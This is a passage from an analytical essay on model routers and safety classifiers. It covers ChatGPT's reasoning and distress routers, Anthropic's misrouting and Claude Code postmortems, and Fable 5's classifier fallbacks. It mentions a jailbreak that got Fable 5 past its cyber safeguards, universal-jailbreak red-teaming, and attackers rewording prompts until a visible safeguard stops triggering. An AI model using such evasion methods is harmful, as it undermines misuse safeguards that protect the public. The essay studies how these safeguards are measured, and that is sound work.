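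A drop in daily use would not show whether the router was a bad policy. A tenant might not come back the next day because they got a complete answer about a deposit, or because they gave up waiting. A third test group, with the same router but a 20-second limit on reasoning, would help separate the effect of the wait from the effect of the answers. Graders could also compare the quality of both models' answers to the requests the router had moved.

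Comparing the weeks before and after the rollback is also unreliable because OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the same day. Free users got a new fast model as they lost automatic reasoning, so any increase in their use of ChatGPT might be due to the improved fast model.

Paying users kept automatic switching for longer, although OpenAI moved it into a settings menu in March 2026. By August, the same model gave these users both quick and more considered answers, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI wanted additional reasoning to feel like the same model taking more time, rather than a different model with its own tone.

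On 14 September 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro as well, but kept automatic switching for safety. ChatGPT Business kept its automatic setting. OpenAI gave no reason or test result in the release note. The change suggests that OpenAI came to prefer leaving the choice to users, but it doesn't show that the router was routing requests badly.

### Claude requests on the wrong servers

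In August 2025, a fault in Anthropic's serving layer sent some requests to the right model but the wrong pool of servers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4, which belonged on the ordinary servers, went to servers configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. A context window is the amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic says that the wrong servers gave degraded responses.

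The fault began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how requests were spread across servers (load balancing) unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. That share can exceed the hourly peak because each person can send many requests. Even at a constant misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

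Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too, so misrouted requests were not independent. Suppose 1,000 people send 20 requests each, and 0.8% of the 20,000 requests go to the wrong servers. With independent routing, about 148 people would be affected, nearly all of them once or twice. If every session stayed with its first server, eight people would get the wrong server for all 20 requests, and the other 992 would be unaffected. Those eight would find Claude consistently worse, even though the overall error rate would be the same. Anthropic reports that some users were affected more severely than others, but not how many had long runs of misrouted requests.

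### Why the usual checks missed it

Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures, spot checks by engineers and releases to small canary groups. It concluded that its evaluations were too noisy and did not capture the problems users were reporting.

The fault was hard to detect from average quality because of its size. Suppose Claude succeeds on 80% of requests on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. These rates are invented because Anthropic did not publish the difference.

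| Share of requests misrouted | Fall in average success | Graded answers needed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | 1,000,000 each |
| 16% | 3.2 points | 2,500 each |

A benchmark of a few thousand questions would therefore have had little chance of detecting the original fault, even if every question had gone through the live routing system. If the benchmark ran on separate test servers, it could not have detected the fault no matter how many live requests were misrouted.

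Benchmarks can also miss mistakes that a model later repairs. Anthropic notes that Claude often recovers well from isolated errors. If Claude breaks a program and fixes it three steps later, a test that scores only the finished program records a success, even though the user waited longer. Counting steps and repairs would make the test more sensitive to these mistakes.

Sticky routing makes spot checks less reliable. If 16% of requests were being misrouted, an engineer who sent 20 independent requests would have only a 3% chance of missing the fault. If all 20 belonged to one session and went to the same server, the chance of missing it would be 84%.

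A misrouted request still returned an answer, so the usual alarms in a canary release might not have gone off. Anthropic doesn't explain how it tested the load-balancing change in canary groups. If it had graded several thousand answers from the canary and from a control group, it might have noticed the effect, as long as the canary reproduced the new distribution of requests. The original fault would have been too small to detect this way.

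Checking the routing directly would have taken far less data. The operator could record each request's length and the pool that served it, then count the short requests in the long-context pool. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a sample of 1,000 independent requests would contain about eight errors on average, and the chance of it containing none would be about one in 3,000. This check needs no graders. It also needs no access to what users wrote, which matters because Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, making the fault harder to investigate.

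The count would alert the operator only if the operator knew that short requests should not be there. An operator that believes two pools give equally good answers may treat the difference as harmless. It can test that belief by sending the same prompts to both pools before either one serves users. If the success rates were 80% and 60%, about 80 prompts on each pool would usually reveal the difference.

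Anthropic began deploying a fix on 4 September and finished on its own platform by 16 September. It also promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve users. Those evaluations would help detect a fault affecting 16% of requests, but counting requests sent to the wrong pool would be much more effective for a fault affecting 0.8%.

### Three changes to Claude Code

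In spring 2026, users again reported that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. None of them sent requests to a different model, but they show that policy errors and implementation faults can both pass extensive testing.

| Change | In effect, 2026 | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Policy |
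| Deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Implementation |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Policy |

The default effort determines how long Claude thinks unless the user chooses otherwise. Anthropic lowered it from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program appeared frozen. Its internal tests showed slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic later decided that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

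Whether lower effort is better depends on how much users value their time. Suppose it reduces success from 80% to 78% and saves 30 seconds. That is worthwhile only for someone who would give up more than four percentage points of success to save a minute. Internal tests can measure the changes in success and time, but not how much success users would give up to save time. Anthropic does not describe an A/B test of the change. Such a test could have shown whether users at medium effort abandoned more tasks or raised the setting themselves.

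Even the settings users choose may not show what they prefer. After the complaints began, Anthropic added notices and a more visible control, but most users stayed at medium. Some may have preferred it, while others may not have noticed the option or known what it did. For the same reason, although few free ChatGPT users had used reasoning before GPT-5, this is weak evidence that the rest didn't want it.

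The second change was meant to make it cheaper to resume an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can see why it made each edit. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, but instead did so on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the fault also made users reach their usage limits sooner, because the software could no longer reuse cached text.

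The change passed human and automated code reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so no test on a fresh session would have caught it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal systems, and the other, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

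A short test could have checked the intended behaviour. The tester would move the clock forward an hour, send three messages and confirm that the reasoning written after the pause was still there. The test would need to run on the public version, with the same experiments switched on or off as for users.

The last change added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing text that Claude Code gives the model before the user's request. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations it ran. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop on one of them for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and withdrew the instruction.

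A drop of that size is easy to miss. If it means a fall from 80% to 77%, a comparison with 500 independent tasks for each version has only about a one in five chance of detecting it. The reported drop could also be due to chance, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of evaluations or the margin of error. Finding it in two models makes chance less likely, though both results came from the same evaluation.

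Anthropic has since raised the default effort to high for most models and extra high for Opus 4.7. It plans to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It will gradually release changes that might reduce the model's intelligence, with a soak period in which engineers watch for problems before extending the change. Anthropic is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. With that access, Opus 4.7 found the deletion fault in the original code change, while Opus 4.6 did not. Because this test used a known fault, it does not show how often the reviewer would find new ones or raise false alarms.

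### Separating causes that overlap

In both episodes, several changes overlapped. Two other faults reached Anthropic's servers on 25 and 26 August 2025, while requests were still being misrouted. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make the model skip its most likely next word. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. It fixed the stray characters on 2 September and began fixing the routing on 4 September, so an improvement that week could not be attributed to either fix alone.

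An operator can sometimes separate the causes by comparing people affected by one fault with people who were not. Suppose Claude Code repeats an earlier edit in 10% of all sessions before 26 March, and afterwards in 18% of sessions that have been idle for an hour and 12% of those that have not. An operator who looked only at the idle sessions before and after that date would attribute the full increase of eight percentage points to the deletion fault. But the rate also rose by two points in sessions that the fault could not affect, so the operator should attribute only six points to it. This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that both kinds of session would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It would fail if, for example, people had begun leaving their hardest tasks idle more often.

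If the load balancer sent short requests to the two pools without regard to their content, the misrouting accidentally created something close to a randomised experiment. Analysts could compare sessions that started on each pool in the same hour, when both were exposed to the other faults. They would have to count sessions instead of requests because the routing was sticky, and check that the pools used the same hardware, since one of the other faults affected only certain chips.

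Anthropic found that the instruction to write less caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, an effect that testing each change alone can miss. With two changes, an operator can randomly assign users to neither, either one or both, but ten changes would require 1,024 combinations. A simpler safeguard is to keep a small random group of users on the old version while everyone else receives the changes. Comparing this group with the rest measures the combined effect but doesn't identify which change caused it.

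## Safety routers in use: ChatGPT in 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Complaints reveal a safety router's false flags much more readily than its misses, because a user whose harmless request is rerouted may notice and complain, while someone whose dangerous request gets through has no reason to report it. This was the case when OpenAI added a safety router to ChatGPT in September 2025 and when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with one in June 2026.

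OpenAI's router is meant to protect users in distress by moving them to a model that answers with more care, while Anthropic's is meant to protect other people by moving requests that could help with a cyberattack or a weapon to a less capable model.

### ChatGPT's router for sensitive conversations

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced a plan to move some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. By 28 September the router was handling live messages. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Nick Turley said OpenAI had "started testing" it and described a wider scope, "sensitive and emotional topics". The router could temporarily switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

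The wider scope changes which flags count as errors. By OpenAI's later estimates, at most about 900 messages in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thinking or emotional reliance. Suppose 20,000 in a million touch on an emotional subject and the router sends them all to another model. At least 95% of its flags are false if it is meant to find only those three kinds of risk, but all of them are correct if it is meant to find emotional messages.

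Users began sending prompts to see what triggered a switch. The Decoder's *ChatGPT quietly switches to a stricter language model* reported that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a model called gpt-5-chat-safety, as did questions about ChatGPT's persona or awareness. A second model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, seemed to answer requests that might involve something illegal. ChatGPT did not notify users of the switches, and some users found the system patronising.

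These probes are good evidence that the router moved harmless messages, but they can't show how often. Suppose users try 100 harmless emotional prompts and the router moves 60. Such prompts would add 0.06 percentage points to the false positive rate if they make up 0.1% of harmless messages, and three points if they make up 5%. People are also more likely to publish a surprising switch than an ordinary answer, and harmless prompts can't be used to measure misses, where the router fails to move a message it should have moved.

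Asking ChatGPT which model was active was also an imperfect check. The router handled each message separately, so the question might go to a different model from the previous message. Asking might even have caused a switch, because questions about ChatGPT's persona could trigger one.

OpenAI could have avoided these problems by having clinicians label a random sample of live messages, as in the Ash audit. It does not appear to have published the router's error rates, the share of messages it rerouted, or a comparison of how users fared with and without it. The October 2025 results discussed earlier cover the updated model and its safeguards together. Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* mentions the routing of sensitive exchanges alongside those results, so readers could easily mistake them for a measure of the router.

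Nobody can now repeat the original comparison in ChatGPT, because OpenAI retired GPT-4o from it on 13 February 2026. Turley was responding to complaints from users of that model. Developers kept access to the same models at that time, so researchers could still compare the models' answers, but they could not observe how a distressed person reacted to a switch partway through a conversation.

### What "less than 5% of sessions" counts

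Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners because of its capabilities in cybersecurity and biology. When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, Anthropic relied on classifiers to make it safe for general use. If a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the request went to Claude Opus 4.8 and the user saw a notice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), developers who called Fable 5 from their own software through the API got a refusal by default and had to set up the fallback to Opus 4.8 themselves.

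In its launch post, Anthropic reported that these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It based this on "early data" in which more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback. The figure is therefore the share of sessions with at least one fallback. It includes both correct and false flags, so it is not a false positive rate, and it does not measure how many people or messages the router affected.

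Suppose Fable 5 handles 1,000 sessions of 20 messages each, and 50 sessions have a fallback. The router has flagged 0.25% of all messages if it flags one in each of those 50 sessions, and 2.5% if it flags ten. Both are consistent with the 5% figure. In the post and its footnotes, Anthropic does not define a session or state whose sessions it counted. It published the figure on launch day, so the data may have come from early-access customers, whose work could differ from that of later users.

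*Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of queries in the shadow test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects, and their 5% figure refers to sessions rather than queries, so the two percentages don't show how much stricter one system is than the other.

Anthropic openly acknowledged that the biology classifier would make Fable 5 fall back to a weaker model on most requests about biology and chemistry, whether or not they looked dangerous. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how a journalist asked "What is protein?" the day after launch and was moved to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 was answering the same question normally. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that his routine incident response and basic forensics work also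 went to Opus 4.8.

Whether such flags are errors depends on the standard. Flagging a question about protein is correct under a very broad rule to divert biology questions, but it is a false positive if the purpose is to stop people making weapons. Anthropic has used "false positive" both for flags outside the classifier's intended scope and for flags on harmless biology questions that the launch rule deliberately covered. A published error rate needs to be accompanied by the definition used.

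### Outside tests and the groups behind the average

Organisations that tried to benchmark Fable 5 triggered the router at very different rates, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into an index, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, the rate was about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

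In a self-published test by seconds0, Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. According to the site, the results describe one configuration at one time, since Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model.

| Test or data | Unit | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data | Sessions with any fallback | Under 5% |
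| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general index | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long agent tasks | About 35% |
| seconds0 | Harmless academic questions | 36% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These rates can all be right. Suppose 4% of sessions concern biology or cybersecurity and the router flags 98% of those, along with 0.5% of the rest. The overall rate is

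$$0.04 \times 98\% + 0.96 \times 0.5\% = 4.4\%$$

A company that uses Fable 5 for contracts would hardly notice the router, but a biology laboratory would have a fallback in almost every session, even though the average is under 5%. The benchmarks overstate how often fallbacks happen in ordinary traffic, because they contain more science.

How a tester counts refusals can affect a model's score more than the model's ability does. Vals AI published one set of scores in which Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and another in which every refusal counted as a failure.

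| | With Opus 4.8's answers | Refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, overall | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Leaving out Opus 4.8's answers to the questions Fable 5 refused changed the overall index by only 0.22 points, but it moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 37.6-point drop on that test came from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the router must have flagged at least 37.6% of the questions.

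Someone using Anthropic's app would have seen results close to the 93% score, while a developer who had not set up a fallback would have seen results close to 56%. Neither score measures how well Fable 5 would have answered the flagged questions itself. Ordinary router logs are similarly hard to interpret because they don't record how a model would have answered the questions routed away from it.

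The gap also shows that Opus 4.8 handled most of these exam questions well, so a false flag did app users little harm. Anthropic says Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex, so a false flag during a week of research could do much more harm.

Agents' Last Exam reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and that the pass rate was 17.6% where the router had diverted some or all of the work to Opus 4.8. The diversion may not explain this gap, because the router chose which tasks to divert, and they may have been harder to begin with. The reported combined rate of 22.0% is also higher than the two separate rates imply. With 35% of tasks diverted, they would average 21.0%, and an average of 22.0% would mean that only about 15% were diverted. The combined score may use different tasks or weights.

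The harm from a false flag also depends on how long the switch lasts. ChatGPT's safety router switched models for one message at a time. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, which have similar safeguards, the less capable model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If a false flag comes at the third of 20 messages, the user may get 18 answers from the weaker model. A count of flags would include only one for that conversation, so an operator should also report the share of answers that each model wrote.

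The checks on those models also cover files, web results and stored memories. A harmless request to summarise a folder could trigger a fallback because one document in it discusses malware. A test set of only typed messages would miss such cases.

### The limits users could not see

Anthropic at first treated requests about developing frontier (the most advanced) language models differently from other subjects. Fable 5 would still answer them, but less effectively and without notifying the user. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) drew attention to the passage in the system card. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the methods Anthropic could use: altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity with "steering vectors", or applying a small amount of extra training.

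Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The published estimate does not include the share of those organisations' answers that would be weakened. Out of a million requests, about 300 would be affected. If all 300 came from organisations that sent 1,000 requests between them, the limits would weaken 30% of those organisations' answers. If the same organisations sent 30,000 requests, the share would be 1%.

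A hidden limit also makes other people's tests unreliable. If a company compares Fable 5 with a rival model on machine-learning engineering and Fable 5 does worse, the company can't tell whether the model is bad at the work or Anthropic has limited it. With a visible fallback, testers can at least separate the affected tasks, as Agents' Last Exam did using the logs.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard. An attacker can learn from each notice which side of the boundary a prompt fell on, and keep rewording the prompt until the notice stops. A hidden safeguard doesn't reveal this, so Anthropic could aim it at a narrower set of requests and release it quickly, with very few false positives.

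That argument has some merit where attackers are concerned, but secrecy also kept users from helping to correct the classifier. A researcher who got a poor answer would not have known to report a false flag, so outsiders could not check the claim that there were very few false flags.

The researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted Anthropic's right to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, but described the hidden limits as the damaging part.

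Anthropic reversed the policy on the evening of 10 June, a day after the launch. It apologised and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It also told Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Anthropic has not quantified this effect of making the limits visible.

### The July redeployment

Fable 5 was in general use for three days before Anthropic withdrew it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past its cyber safeguards, and on 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new cyber classifier.

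According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work.

That conclusion relies on what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The classifier is designed to flag requests that are probably harmless but close to dangerous ones. A slightly disguised request may get past the boundary and still fall within the margin, where a successful evasion does little damage. A wider margin protects better against small evasions, but every request inside it is a likely false flag. Anthropic had made Fable 5's margin much larger than any earlier model's.

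The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this result doesn't measure the router's overall sensitivity. If the technique accounts for 10% of attacks, and the classifier stops 99% of those but only 60% of the rest, it stops about 64% of all attacks. The overall share stopped is likely to fall once attackers learn that the technique no longer works and switch to others.

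Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but gave no rate. Programming is one of Fable 5's main uses, so even a small increase could affect many people. If 60% of sessions involve code and the new classifier triggers a fallback in another 1% of those, the share of all sessions with a fallback rises by 0.6 percentage points. A shadow test on coding requests could have measured the increase in advance.

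### What a fall in fallbacks does not prove

On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained it. By then, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 5, a newer model. Biology fallbacks fell by 85% in Anthropic's own tests, but the main text of the announcement omits the number of requests, the fallback rate before the update, and the share of dangerous requests that the old and new classifiers caught.

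The same fall could result from a better classifier or a less strict one. Suppose the original classifier flags 10,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous.

| | Fallbacks | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests moved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 1.0% |
| Better classifier | 1,500 | 100 | 1,400 | 6.7% |
| Laxer classifier | 1,500 | 40 | 1,460 | 2.7% |

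Both updates cut fallbacks by 85% and improve precision, but the laxer classifier lets 60 dangerous requests reach Fable 5. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests, those with both beneficial and dangerous applications. Without a miss rate, a reader cannot tell how many of these requests would still get through.

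Starting with a broad classifier makes this check easier. If a narrower classifier flags only requests that the old one also flagged, testers can find every new miss among the old one's flags. In the example, they could label a random 3,000 of the 8,500 requests that the update would release. If none were dangerous, the upper limit on the share of dangerous requests would be about 0.1%, or roughly eight or nine of the 8,500. That could still be nearly a tenth of the 100 dangerous requests, so testers would also want to label the most suspicious ones. This method can't find dangerous requests that the broad classifier already missed.

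The average reduction also may not show which users benefited. Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks for questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology. It kept the fallback for virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research. If everyday questions made up 90% of biology fallbacks, removing 94% of those would cut the total by about 85%, even if virologists had as many fallbacks as before.

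The number of fallbacks in live traffic can fall because users change their behaviour. A biologist who gives up on Fable 5 stops triggering fallbacks, as does one who learns to avoid certain words. Testing both classifiers on the same stored requests removes this effect.

A change in the rules can also lower the number of false positives. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, about the version released in September 2026, reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Anthropic attributes part of the reduction to letting Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. If the old classifier flagged 1,000 harmless requests, and 400 of them were searches for vulnerabilities, allowing those searches would remove 400 flags without making the classifier any better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. Greater accuracy would then need to remove only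 another 200 to reach 60%.

Anthropic probably has estimates of its false positive rates by category, but its help page for Opus 5 and 5.5 doesn't include them. On that page, Anthropic explains that it charges for some refusals in biology, distillation (copying a model's abilities into another one) and language-model development because its false positive rates are lowest there. Ranking the categories this way requires some estimate of each rate.

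### Releasing a broad router early

Anthropic said it started with a broad classifier because misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic, and because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed everyone's access by "weeks or months". In the system card, it acknowledged that it had put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

This argument is strong for most users. A lawyer or an accountant got a better model in June instead of perhaps September. Even a biologist lost less than the complaints suggest, because without the early launch they would have been using Opus 4.8 anyway. The comparison with a precise router is unfair if Anthropic did not yet have one.

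A fallback in the middle of a long task can still disrupt work planned around the stronger model. Defenders who respond to attacks lose a tool that could help them, while attackers may find another. Anthropic set up access programmes for verified researchers, but these leave out independent scientists and students who do not qualify. The hidden limits also made some users doubt whether Fable 5's answers were the best it could produce, and that doubt could outlast the policy.

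The possibility of catastrophe supports a broad router over a narrow one, but it does not by itself support an early release over a late one. Before the launch, no member of the public could get a dangerous answer from Fable 5. Afterwards, anyone whose request the router missed could. An early release is worthwhile if

$$W b > N m h$$

where $W$ is the number of weeks of delay it avoids, $b$ is the benefit of access per week, $N$ is the number of serious attempts at misuse in that time, $m$ is the share that succeed in getting past the safeguards, and $h$ is the expected harm from each success. A broad router lowers $m$. The prospect of a catastrophe raises $h$, which makes both a broad router and a longer wait more attractive.

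The decision therefore depends heavily on the miss rate. Out of 1,000 serious attempts, one gets through at a miss rate of 0.1% and 50 get through at 5%. If other models can give the same help, as in the Amazon case, $h$ is small. Anthropic can't assume that $h$ is small in biology, where it argues that Fable 5 could give malicious users capabilities they could not find elsewhere.

Anthropic tested for misses before launch. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that removes the safeguards across a wide range of tasks, and found none. One partner sent harmful cyber requests with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. These results suggest that the cyber safeguards were difficult to evade, but they do not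 measure $m$ for live traffic. The search for universal jailbreaks also did not rule out narrower ones, like the technique that Amazon found.

Frequent interruptions can also create false assurance, because a router that flags "What is protein?" may still miss a dangerous request. In the seconds0 test, the classifier blocked every high-school biology question but only 73% of the virology questions. All of the questions were harmless, so letting some through was not a failure. But the classifier was stricter on the less dangerous subject, so its strictness on easy questions is little evidence of how well it would recognise a disguised request from an expert.

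The case for early release was different for ChatGPT because people in distress were already talking to GPT-4o, and each week without a router left them with a model that OpenAI considered less suitable. Anyone the router missed was no worse off than before, so OpenAI most needed to know whether switching models helped or harmed people. With Fable 5, a miss gave someone access to abilities that had not been public before, so the most important missing number was the share of dangerous requests that still reached the model.
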